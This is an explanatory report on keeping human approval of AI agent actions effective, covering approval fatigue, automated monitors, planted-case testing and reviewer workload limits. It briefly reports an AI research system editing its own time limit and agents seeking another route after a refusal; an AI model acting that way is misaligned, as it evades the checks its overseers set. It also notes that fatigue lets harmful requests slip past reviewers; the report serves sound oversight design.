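# Keeping human review of capable AI meaningful when there is too much to review

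## Why reviewers stop reading what they approve

Human review of AI systems means requiring a person's approval before an AI system carries out a plan or an action. It matters most for AI agents, which take a goal in ordinary language, work out the steps towards it and carry them out by running programs, editing files, sending messages or spending money. A request is a plan or single action that an agent submits for approval, and the reviewer is the person who approves or refuses it. Lawmakers rely heavily on human review. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes human control as the premise of every framework for governing AI. That premise holds only if reviewers refuse harmful requests. Decades of research on people who watch radar, dismiss warnings and inspect images give several separate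 reasons to doubt that reviewers will.

### One approval from start to finish

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a slow nightly data job finish before morning. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, divides the agent's work into two parts. A language model interprets the goal and breaks it into a plan. An action layer, the software that connects the model to files, programs and outside services, then carries out the plan. At some point the agent reaches a step that its settings do not let it take alone, such as deleting a folder of old results on a shared server. It pauses, and a prompt shows the engineer the command, perhaps a line of explanation, and buttons to accept or refuse. The command runs if the engineer accepts, and the agent stops or looks for another way if the engineer refuses.

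The approval prompt shows the command, but not whether another team still needs the folder or whether the agent misread the goal three steps earlier. Passi and Singh call the space between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap", and one of their examples suggests how harmless a failure can look. The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research, ran its experiments under a time limit. When experiments overran, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have tried to make the experiments faster. On an approval screen, that edit might well have appeared as a change to a single number. Reviewers would probably have approved it as routine unless they knew why the limit existed.

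Prompts of this kind are a burden only in large numbers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and that its systems analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Reading those decisions at ten seconds each would take more than 17,000 people working full time for a month. Anthropic instead uses an automated monitor, which screens every action before it runs and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system goes through the records afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and sends about 50 of them to people. Sending a case to a person, rather than allowing or blocking it automatically, is called escalation.

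These are one company's figures about itself, and few organisations have comparable systems. The Decoder reported that even at Anthropic, human code review had already become the new bottleneck. Passi and Singh argue that agents lose much of their practical value if people must review every action, but that oversight is nominal if people see too little, because an approval prompt then gives the appearance of supervision without the conditions for it.

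### Catch rate, false alarms and base rate

Three quantities describe how well a review works. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the review stops. A false alarm is a harmless request that someone or something flags or stops. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful, and it is usually very small. With invented numbers:

1. Agents submit 10,000 requests in a week.
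2. Ten of these are harmful, so the base rate is 0.1%.
3. The other 9,990 are harmless.
4. The reviewer stops 7 of the 10 harmful requests, a catch rate of 70%.
5. Three harmful requests go through.
6. The reviewer also stops 1% of the harmless requests, which makes about 100 false alarms.
7. The reviewer therefore stops about 107 requests in all.
8. Of those 107, only 7 deserved it, or about one in fifteen.
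9. At a minute per request, the review takes 167 hours, the full-time work of more than four people.
10. Someone who approved everything unread would have a catch rate of zero and would still be right 99.9% of the time.

The careful reviewer, with three misses and 100 false alarms, is right only 99.0% of the time, so an organisation that counts correct decisions will rate someone who reads nothing above someone who reads everything. Daily experience also discourages careful reading, because about fourteen of every fifteen refusals turn out to have held up harmless work. Analysts who defend computer networks already face long queues of alerts, most of them false positives, and *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes their work as tedious and monotonous. The assumed catch rate of 70% is also generous, since paid testers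 in one experiment caught 13.6%.

### Four ways to miss what is on the screen

Approval fatigue occurs when reviewers pay less attention to each request as requests pile up, until they approve out of habit. The term covers several mechanisms that have different remedies.

The oldest explanation in the research literature is the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's performance as they watch continuously for rare events. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British air force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radars. In his experiment, people watched a moving clock hand for rare irregularities and detected fewer of them as time went on. The decline typically sets in within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models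 for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, and it comes sooner when the task is harder.

It is less clear what declines. *Beyond detection rate* points out that when a watcher's detection rate falls, the watcher may have become worse at telling signals from noise, or may only have become more reluctant to report a signal, which is a change in response bias. Signal detection theory separates the two by looking at false alarms as well as hits. *The vigilance decrement*, a survey of the field's first 75 years, finds no good agreement on how changes in vigilance affect detection. Reviewing also differs from vigilance experiments, in which the signals are brief. A request stays on the screen until the reviewer answers it, so a tired reviewer is more likely to read it with less care than to miss it.

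Habit can affect even a well-rested reviewer. Psychologists define habituation as a weakening of response that comes from repetition and not from sensory or motor fatigue. *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* applies this definition to user interfaces. Habituation can be quick. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *When information security depends on font size* notes that people may also disregard a warning they have never seen because it resembles familiar ones. This is a problem for agent software that uses the same dialogue box for reading a file and for deleting a database. Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let more actions through automatically, according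 to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, though some of that may be a deliberate choice to intervene during the work instead.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough checking. It is a response to the source of the proposal, whereas habit is a response to the prompt, so redesigning a dialogue box might disrupt the habit without reducing the bias. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed faulty prompts without cross-checking them. Error rates were around 55% in scenarios where the pilots had the information they needed to catch the error. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own experiments that systems that gave people direct answers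 led to greater reliance over time, and that this reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors when the guidance was later wrong. Passi and Singh conclude that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

### Rare harm is easier to miss

The last of the four comes from the rarity of what reviewers are looking for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They almost never reported a tool that was absent (0.03% of the time). Wolfe and colleagues explained that after a long run of pictures without a tool, people gave up searching in less time than it takes on average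 to find one.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, accepted the result but disputed the explanation. They showed 20 young adults 1,400 similar pictures each and let half of them press a key to reverse their last answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Misses, Wolfe and colleagues | Misses, Fleck and Mitroff, no correction | Misses, Fleck and Mitroff, with correction key |
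|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 10% |
| 1% (Wolfe and colleagues) or 2% (Fleck and Mitroff) | 30% | 31% | 10% |

With the key, the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool, but only after pressing "absent" out of habit. This is encouraging for anyone designing an approval screen, since an undo button is easy to add, provided the action can still be undone. But each half of the study had only ten people, they answered in under three seconds on average, and even with the key their miss rate rose from 4% to 10% when tools were rare.

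Haste may not be the only reason people miss rare targets. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including forced slower responses and two searchers working together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and these also raised false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff's explanation for the slowing experiment was that people penalised for speed may just wait before they begin to look. If they are right, a rule that makes reviewers wait may not make them read.

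*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained screeners also miss rare targets. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, and suggests that one reason is that its task was fairly easy. Misses may rise more steeply when targets are rarer than in most laboratory tests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for 78 kinds of illegal item in a game spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

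Nobody in these experiments read an agent's plan, so the 30% miss rate may not apply to approvals. Reviewers probably do miss more problems when problems are rarer, though, and agent work may be an extreme case. Anthropic's monitor blocked about 0.002% of decisions, a share several hundred times smaller than the share of trials with targets in the 2005 experiment's rarest condition, though not every blocked action was necessarily harmful. Telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to help much. Fleck and Mitroff warned their volunteers against automatically answering "absent", and those without the correction key still missed 31% of the rarest targets.

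### The reviewer who reads everything and still cannot tell

In each case so far, the reviewer could have caught the harm by reading properly. The fifth cause affects even reviewers who do, because the system that wrote the plan understands the task better than they do. The World Economic Forum article gives a rough sense of this gap with scores on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Human experts with PhDs answer about 65% correctly, and the leading model of 2026 about 94%. Exam scores are an imperfect guide to reviewing, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Researchers have begun to test how far that advantage extends when people judge work they cannot fully check.

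Passi and Singh observed the problem in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists gave coding agents ordinary research tasks. Some agents appeared to finish, and only a closer look revealed that the result relied on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. A reviewer who didn't know the biology could have approved that work even when alert and with nothing else to review that day.

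An organisation can tell a tired reviewer from an outmatched one by giving the person a single request, a quiet morning and no deadline. Only the tired reviewer will then catch the harm. An organisation can therefore halve its queue and pay for the extra staff without improving the review of requests its reviewers never understood. Each condition can also make the other worse. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, and raises the question of when that lawyer loses the ability, gained from drafting contracts, to sense that a clause is missing.

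### Six designs and the causes they address

Six designs for a review process respond to these causes, and only the last takes on the outmatched reviewer directly.

- A limit on volume caps how many requests each reviewer receives, to counter the vigilance decrement and the habit of clicking through.
- Sorting by risk puts requests into risk tiers, classes that all get the same depth of review because they could do similar harm, so that trivial prompts stop teaching reviewers to approve.
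- A monitor, an AI model that is usually weaker and better understood than the one it supervises, scores requests and decides which ones people see, which should make harmful requests less rare in the human queue.
- A hold is a fixed period that must pass before anyone can approve a request or an agent can carry it out, and its target is the hasty click that comes from habit.
- A change of reviewer brings in a rested person or adds a second one, against the vigilance decrement and against the trust that one person has built up in one agent.
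- Splitting a plan into steps that people can check separately gives a reviewer who cannot judge the whole plan something smaller to judge.

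## Measure what the present review catches

The approval rate is very little help in judging whether review works, because harmful requests are so rare. If 0.5% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% and one who reads nothing and approves everything approves 100%. A reviewer who refuses five harmless requests in 1,000 and lets the five harmful ones through also approves 99.5%. Organisations usually look at this figure first because their software already records it.

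An approval rate of exactly 100% over a long run of requests is a bad sign. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for checking software that AI models write and test, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. If 0.5% of requests are harmful, a reviewer who catches 70% of them should refuse three or four in every 1,000 requests, and would approve all 1,000 only about 3% of the time. However, a few refusals don't prove that a reviewer is careful.

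Asking reviewers what they catch can't replace a test, because they may not know what they missed. In the preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which looked at how 12 people use AI day to day, users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. The direct test is a planted case, a request known to be harmful that has been made safe and put into the ordinary queue to see whether reviewers catch it. The organisation knows the right answer in advance, so it can count catches and misses.

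### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran a test of this kind before it changed how Claude Code handles permissions. In the new default, called auto mode, an AI classifier checks each action and blocks dangerous ones, and most approval prompts no longer appear. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the classifier with people.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

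The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
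| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone. Of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, people caught about one in twenty.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. One would expect this pattern from approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compares different people instead of following anyone as they tire. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic also gives no counts behind the two percentages and does not say how it chose the moment of the swap. The early figure is in some ways more worrying, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands before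 a long session could have tired them. Most of the misses in this study therefore need some explanation other than the number of prompts.

The 13.6% figure may not hold in other workplaces. Anthropic sells the product that the results favour, and it published them in the announcement of that product's new default. The testers were not working on their own code, so a deleted database would not have harmed them, and people may take more care with their own projects. On the other hand, knowing that they were being watched may have made the testers more careful. They were also not trained reviewers, and nobody had told them that stopping dangerous commands was what mattered, which a person employed to approve requests would know.

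Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate from the study for either the testers or the classifier. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so we cannot tell from the catch rates alone how much of the difference comes from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to block. Even so, a gap of 75 points is large. Willison (2026), a software developer outside Anthropic who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

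### People can do much better than 13.6%

An independent experiment from the same month produced a very different number. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. In one version, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required.

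The conditions were far easier. More than a third of the requests were bad, the session took about 11 minutes, and judging requests was the participants' only job. The harms were also milder, and not everyone would call all of them harms. Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. A reviewer's catch rate therefore depends heavily on which cases the tester chooses, how often they come up and what else the reviewer is doing, so no published figure can replace a measurement of the organisation's own queue.

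Yan's experiment gives another reason to distrust self-reports. A second group set standing rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who judged every action. Yet both groups reported a high sense of control, and their ratings did not differ reliably.

### Prompts approved and plans rejected

Anthropic's article also contains usage data that managers may mistake for a measure of review quality. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click by reflex. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), put the figure at 93% in March. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look harder at plans.

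Both readings may be correct, but the two rates alone do not show that plan review catches more harm, because neither measures how many requests were harmful. Most permission prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic grants, so approving 97% of them could be close to right. Users can reject a harmless plan because it is clumsy, because it is aimed at the wrong feature or because they have changed their minds. If users reject 39 of 100 plans but approve the only one that would do damage, the rejection rate is 39% even though the review caught no harmful plans.

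Developers' own accounts of why they intervene support this caution. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. The question covered interventions in general, so the answers don't directly explain Anthropic's 39%, but they suggest that much pushback concerns quality rather than danger. To test whether people catch more when they review plans, someone would have to show the same reviewers harmful plans and matched harmful single commands.

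### Careful about code, less careful about actions

The survey also gives organisations a reason not to assume that developers who carefully review an agent's code also carefully review its actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers how thoroughly they review the code an agent writes, and how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

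Developers who knew about the risks did not review more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of any. The association held after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review for six of the seven action types. But developers who inspected the line-by-line record of the agent's changes were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands.

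These findings are self-reported, and people may well understate a habit they are not proud of. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey platform, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless, duplicate and suspect ones. They did not claim that the sample represents developers in general. The survey also doesn't show why people have the habit. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline more than trust in the agent.

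Only 20% of the developers in the survey logged or audited what their agents did. Most of the rest would have trouble working out even their approval rate, let alone a catch rate.

### Airports plant threats every day

Airports have been doing this for decades. At many of them, the X-ray machine projects a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife onto the image of a real passenger's bag. The technique, called threat image projection, is usually applied to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose score falls below a threshold. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a supplier's page, says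 the company has supported the regulated British scheme for more than 20 years.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores predict how well screeners find real threats. They compared scores from about 1.2 million projected images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which recruits tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projected items also found more real ones, and the odds of finding the item in a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in the projection score. But screeners scored higher on the projections than in the covert tests, where they found 79% of the items. Buser and colleagues conclude that airports can use the scores to compare screeners or track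 detection over time, but should not expect a screener who finds 90% of projections to find 90% of real threats.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that medical laboratories must process test samples, whose known results are withheld from them, alongside real patients' samples or face sanctions. The paper found no published test of this kind for the people at AI companies who review what AI monitors escalate. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

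Regulators have begun to suggest this method for AI decisions. *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to write a test plan with a sample size, a target accuracy and an acceptable tolerance. Its optional measures include "mystery shopping exercises", in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information.

### How to plant a case

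The airport scheme and Anthropic's experiment between them suggest a workable procedure for approval queues.

1. **Write realistic cases.** Start from past incidents, near misses and requests that reviewers rightly refused, and change the details. A good case might be a clean-up command that deletes a shared folder on which another team depends. Cover the range of harms that the review exists to stop, since Yan's participants caught very different shares of different actions.
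2. **Make them safe.** Anthropic changed only the words on the screen, so a wrong approval did nothing. Approving a planted case should lead to an imitation command that has no effect, and the agent's real request should then return to the queue for an ordinary decision.
3. **Insert them where the agent submits its requests.** A case that starts on the reviewer's screen cannot reveal how many requests never get there. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether, according to Anthropic.
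4. **Spread them at random over the day.** Include the end of long shifts, and record how many requests the reviewer had already handled. Without that number, nobody can tell whether catches fall with volume.
5. **Announce the programme but never the case.** Airport screeners know that the system tests them. Someone outside the review team should hold the list of planted cases.
6. **Decide beforehand what counts as a catch.** Refusal clearly does, and so perhaps does escalation to a colleague. Agents often look for another route after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* describes, so a reviewer who refuses the first attempt and approves the second has not stopped the harm.
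7. **Record results by reviewer.** Note the type of case, the decision and the time spent on it, so that a good average does not hide one person who approves everything.
8. **Tell the reviewer straight away.** Otherwise someone who catches a planted case may start investigating an incident that never happened, and someone who misses one learns nothing from it.

Planted harmful cases measure only the catch rate, which a frightened reviewer can raise by refusing everything. Planting harmless requests that look alarming, and counting how many the reviewer stops, measures false alarms too. Buser and colleagues could not calculate false alarms at their airport because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which broke minor rules about liquids or laptops.

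### How many cases it takes

The number depends on the question. To estimate a catch rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, an organisation needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

planted cases. For a catch rate of 80% and a margin of 10 points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62 cases. If reviewers catch 50 of the 62, the true rate probably lies between 70% and 90%.

Noticing a change takes more, because chance affects both measurements. To detect a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each period needs about

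n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. The 1.96 holds the risk of reporting a change that did not happen to one in twenty, and the 0.84 gives a four-in-five chance of noticing a real one. A fall from 80% to 60% requires 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 cases per period.

| Purpose | Planted cases needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate an 80% catch rate to within 10 points | 62 |
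| Estimate an 80% catch rate to within 5 points | 246 |
| Detect a fall from 80% to 50% | about 36 in each period |
| Detect a fall from 80% to 60% | about 80 in each period |
| Detect a fall from 80% to 70% | about 290 in each period |

At a planting rate of 2%, five reviewers who each handle 100 requests a day would together see ten planted cases a day and reach 80 in eight working days. A single reviewer would need eight weeks. Both formulas assume that cases are independent. This is optimistic for a small team, where one careless person can account for most of the misses, so small teams should plant more cases.

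An individual reviewer's score becomes reliable only after many cases. Someone who catches 8 cases out of 10 might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so disciplining a reviewer over two misses in a week mostly punishes bad luck. At the airport, a screener had to see roughly 100 projected images before the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences between them. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the person, which took 214 images on average.

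A disastrous review process can be detected much sooner. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% would catch three or fewer out of ten planted cases only about once in a thousand trials. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch that few about 96% of the time. Ten cases are therefore enough for a first look, and an organisation that has never tested its review could learn within days whether it has a serious problem.

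### Too many cases, or too obvious

Planting test requests more often measures the catch rate sooner, but probably raises it above what it would be without planting, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. In a queue of 10,000 requests with 10 harmful ones, planting at 2% adds 200 more, so reviewers see twenty tests for every real threat. If reviewers missed harmful requests as often as people missed tools in the searches that Wolfe and colleagues studied, a team that plants at 10% could measure a catch rate of 84% when its reviewers would catch only 70% at a planting rate of 1%.

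Airports want this effect because the extra targets keep screeners searching. An approval queue could benefit in the same way, but the score would then apply only while requests are planted at the same rate. Reviewers may also start to treat finding planted requests as their job. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projection. They therefore advise airports to keep running covert tests alongside the projections. An organisation could likewise ask outsiders to submit an occasional harmful request that isn't recorded in the planting system.

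Recognisable cases inflate the score more directly. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 airport screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% either had a visual flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto bags. A screener who learns to spot them can score well without getting any better at finding weapons.

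Reviewers could recognize planted requests just as easily, for example because a request names a server that does not exist or has no earlier steps in the agent's log. It helps to ask reviewers after each catch whether they had guessed that it was a test. A rising score may also mean that reviewers have learned to recognize the tests. Scores at Buser's airport rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had got used to the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of them every year. They advise replacing more of the easy images once the average approaches 90%. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) had already recommended a large library of items that represent the real threats.

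Cases can also be too hard. If the approval screen doesn't show that another team uses the folder, nobody can refuse the deletion for the right reason, and the miss is due more to the screen than to the reviewer. To distinguish such cases from lapses of attention, an organisation can change the details of the missed cases and show them to reviewers again, one at a time and without a deadline.

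## Limit how many requests each reviewer receives

Suppose five reviewers each have 360 minutes a day for reviewing, and a careful review takes four minutes. Together they have 1,800 minutes, enough for 450 careful reviews, or 90 each. If agents submit 2,000 requests a day, reviewers who look at all of them can spend an average of only 54 seconds on each. Even if they are told to be thorough, they can review only 450 carefully, which leaves 1,550 unreviewed.

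The four-minute figure should come from measurement. A reasonable source is the time reviewers spend on planted cases that they catch, because a quick approval doesn't show how long a proper reading takes.

### Leave slack in the queue

Even 450 requests a day is too many to plan for, because requests do not arrive evenly. For one reviewer and requests that arrive at random, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

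mean time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

A reviewer who needs four minutes on average can handle 15 requests an hour. If 12 arrive each hour, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and a request takes an average of 1/(15 − 12) hours, or 20 minutes, including both the wait and the review. If 14.25 arrive, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, and the average rises to 1/(15 − 14.25) hours, or 80 minutes. A 19% increase in requests therefore quadruples the average time. At 15 an hour, the average wait has no upper bound.

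Five reviewers who share one queue do much better than five with separate queues, because a request rarely gets stuck behind one slow case. The equivalent formula for several servers gives times of about 6 minutes at 80% utilisation and 18 minutes at 95%. An organisation that wants to keep its reviewers at 80% should plan for 360 requests a day, all in one shared queue.

The formula assumes that reviewers work at a fixed speed. But reviewers who see the queue growing can shorten it by reading less, so a queue that stays short on the busiest days may mean they are reading too little.

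### Output doubled, but careful review did not

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer proposes and a colleague usually reviews before it joins the shared code. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

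Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

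If the share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while volume tripled, the number of unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold. The number that received a written comment rose by roughly two thirds, only a little more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment doubled. Reviewers seem to have reached a limit on how many pull requests they can review carefully, although they may have read some of those they approved without comment carefully too.

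It is less clear that this did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

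They advise organisations to plan review capacity as carefully as they plan output, and to set targets for the amount and depth of review. Handing the overflow to AI reviewers may not be enough. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that growing volume may push teams to adopt AI review, but its results did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem.

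### A model of a reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a small simulation to ask whether sending people more requests can make a system less safe. It works as follows:

1. Turan wrote labels for 125 actions that a coding agent might take. He marked 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous.
2. A language model, with some fixed rules for the clear cases, gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100.
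3. Actions below a chosen threshold ran automatically. The rest went to a simulated reviewer.
4. The reviewer caught each dangerous action with a probability that depended on how many requests had come before it.
5. Turan moved the threshold up and down and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because nobody saw them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

The reviewer's reliability after ℓ requests is

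r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests. Each further request costs two percentage points, so reliability is 80% at request 35 and 60% at request 45. From request 65 onwards it stays at 20%.

| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
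|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, then, escalating 64% of actions lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, against 57% when the reviewer sees everything.

Turan's percentages are a poor guide to how any real team would perform. He assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and he says plainly that the result follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, before their performance declined further. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, a share no working queue would have.

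The result also depends on the order of the requests. In the formula, an extra request does harm only by making the reviewer less likely to catch later ones. If the reviewer saw the most dangerous actions first, adding milder ones at the end could only raise the number of catches, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five. A live queue can't be ordered perfectly, since nobody knows what will arrive later in the day. But the model supports the conclusion that harmless requests do damage when they tire the reviewer before dangerous ones arrive, which is a narrower claim than "more oversight is worse".

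Turan also reports that language models playing the role of reviewers agreed only moderately on which actions were risky, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The model playing a "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the one playing a "cautious" reviewer called 45 safe. People may well disagree as much, but the experiment did not test them.

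An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones, which is another reason to limit how many requests each person receives.

An organisation can replace Turan's assumed curve with its own by plotting the share of planted cases a reviewer catches against the number of requests they had already handled that day. If the catch rate falls after about 60 requests, a limit of 90 is too high. If the rate is low from the first request and stays flat, a limit will not help much because something other than the number of requests is causing the misses.

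### A hundred slides a day

The best precedent comes from cancer screening, where cytotechnologists examine cervical smears under a microscope for abnormal cells. Their work is much like approving requests, because most smears are normal and look alike, and the person must find the few that are not.

Section 493.1274 of Title 42 in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lets one person examine at most 100 cytology slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. Over eight hours, that is an average of 4.8 minutes a slide. The limit is proportionately lower for people who spend fewer hours examining slides, and it applies to a person's total across all the laboratories where they work.

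The regulation also requires a personal limit for each cytotechnologist, within the overall maximum. A supervisor sets this limit based on measured performance and must reassess it at least every six months. To measure performance, 10% of the cases the person called negative are rechecked, and their readings of abnormal cases are compared with the supervisor's. The personal limit is probably the part most worth copying, because it ties each person's workload to what they catch.

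What the limit should be is much less certain. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the United Kingdom. New York currently allows 80 gynecologic slides, but proposed revisions in the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) appear to raise this to 100.

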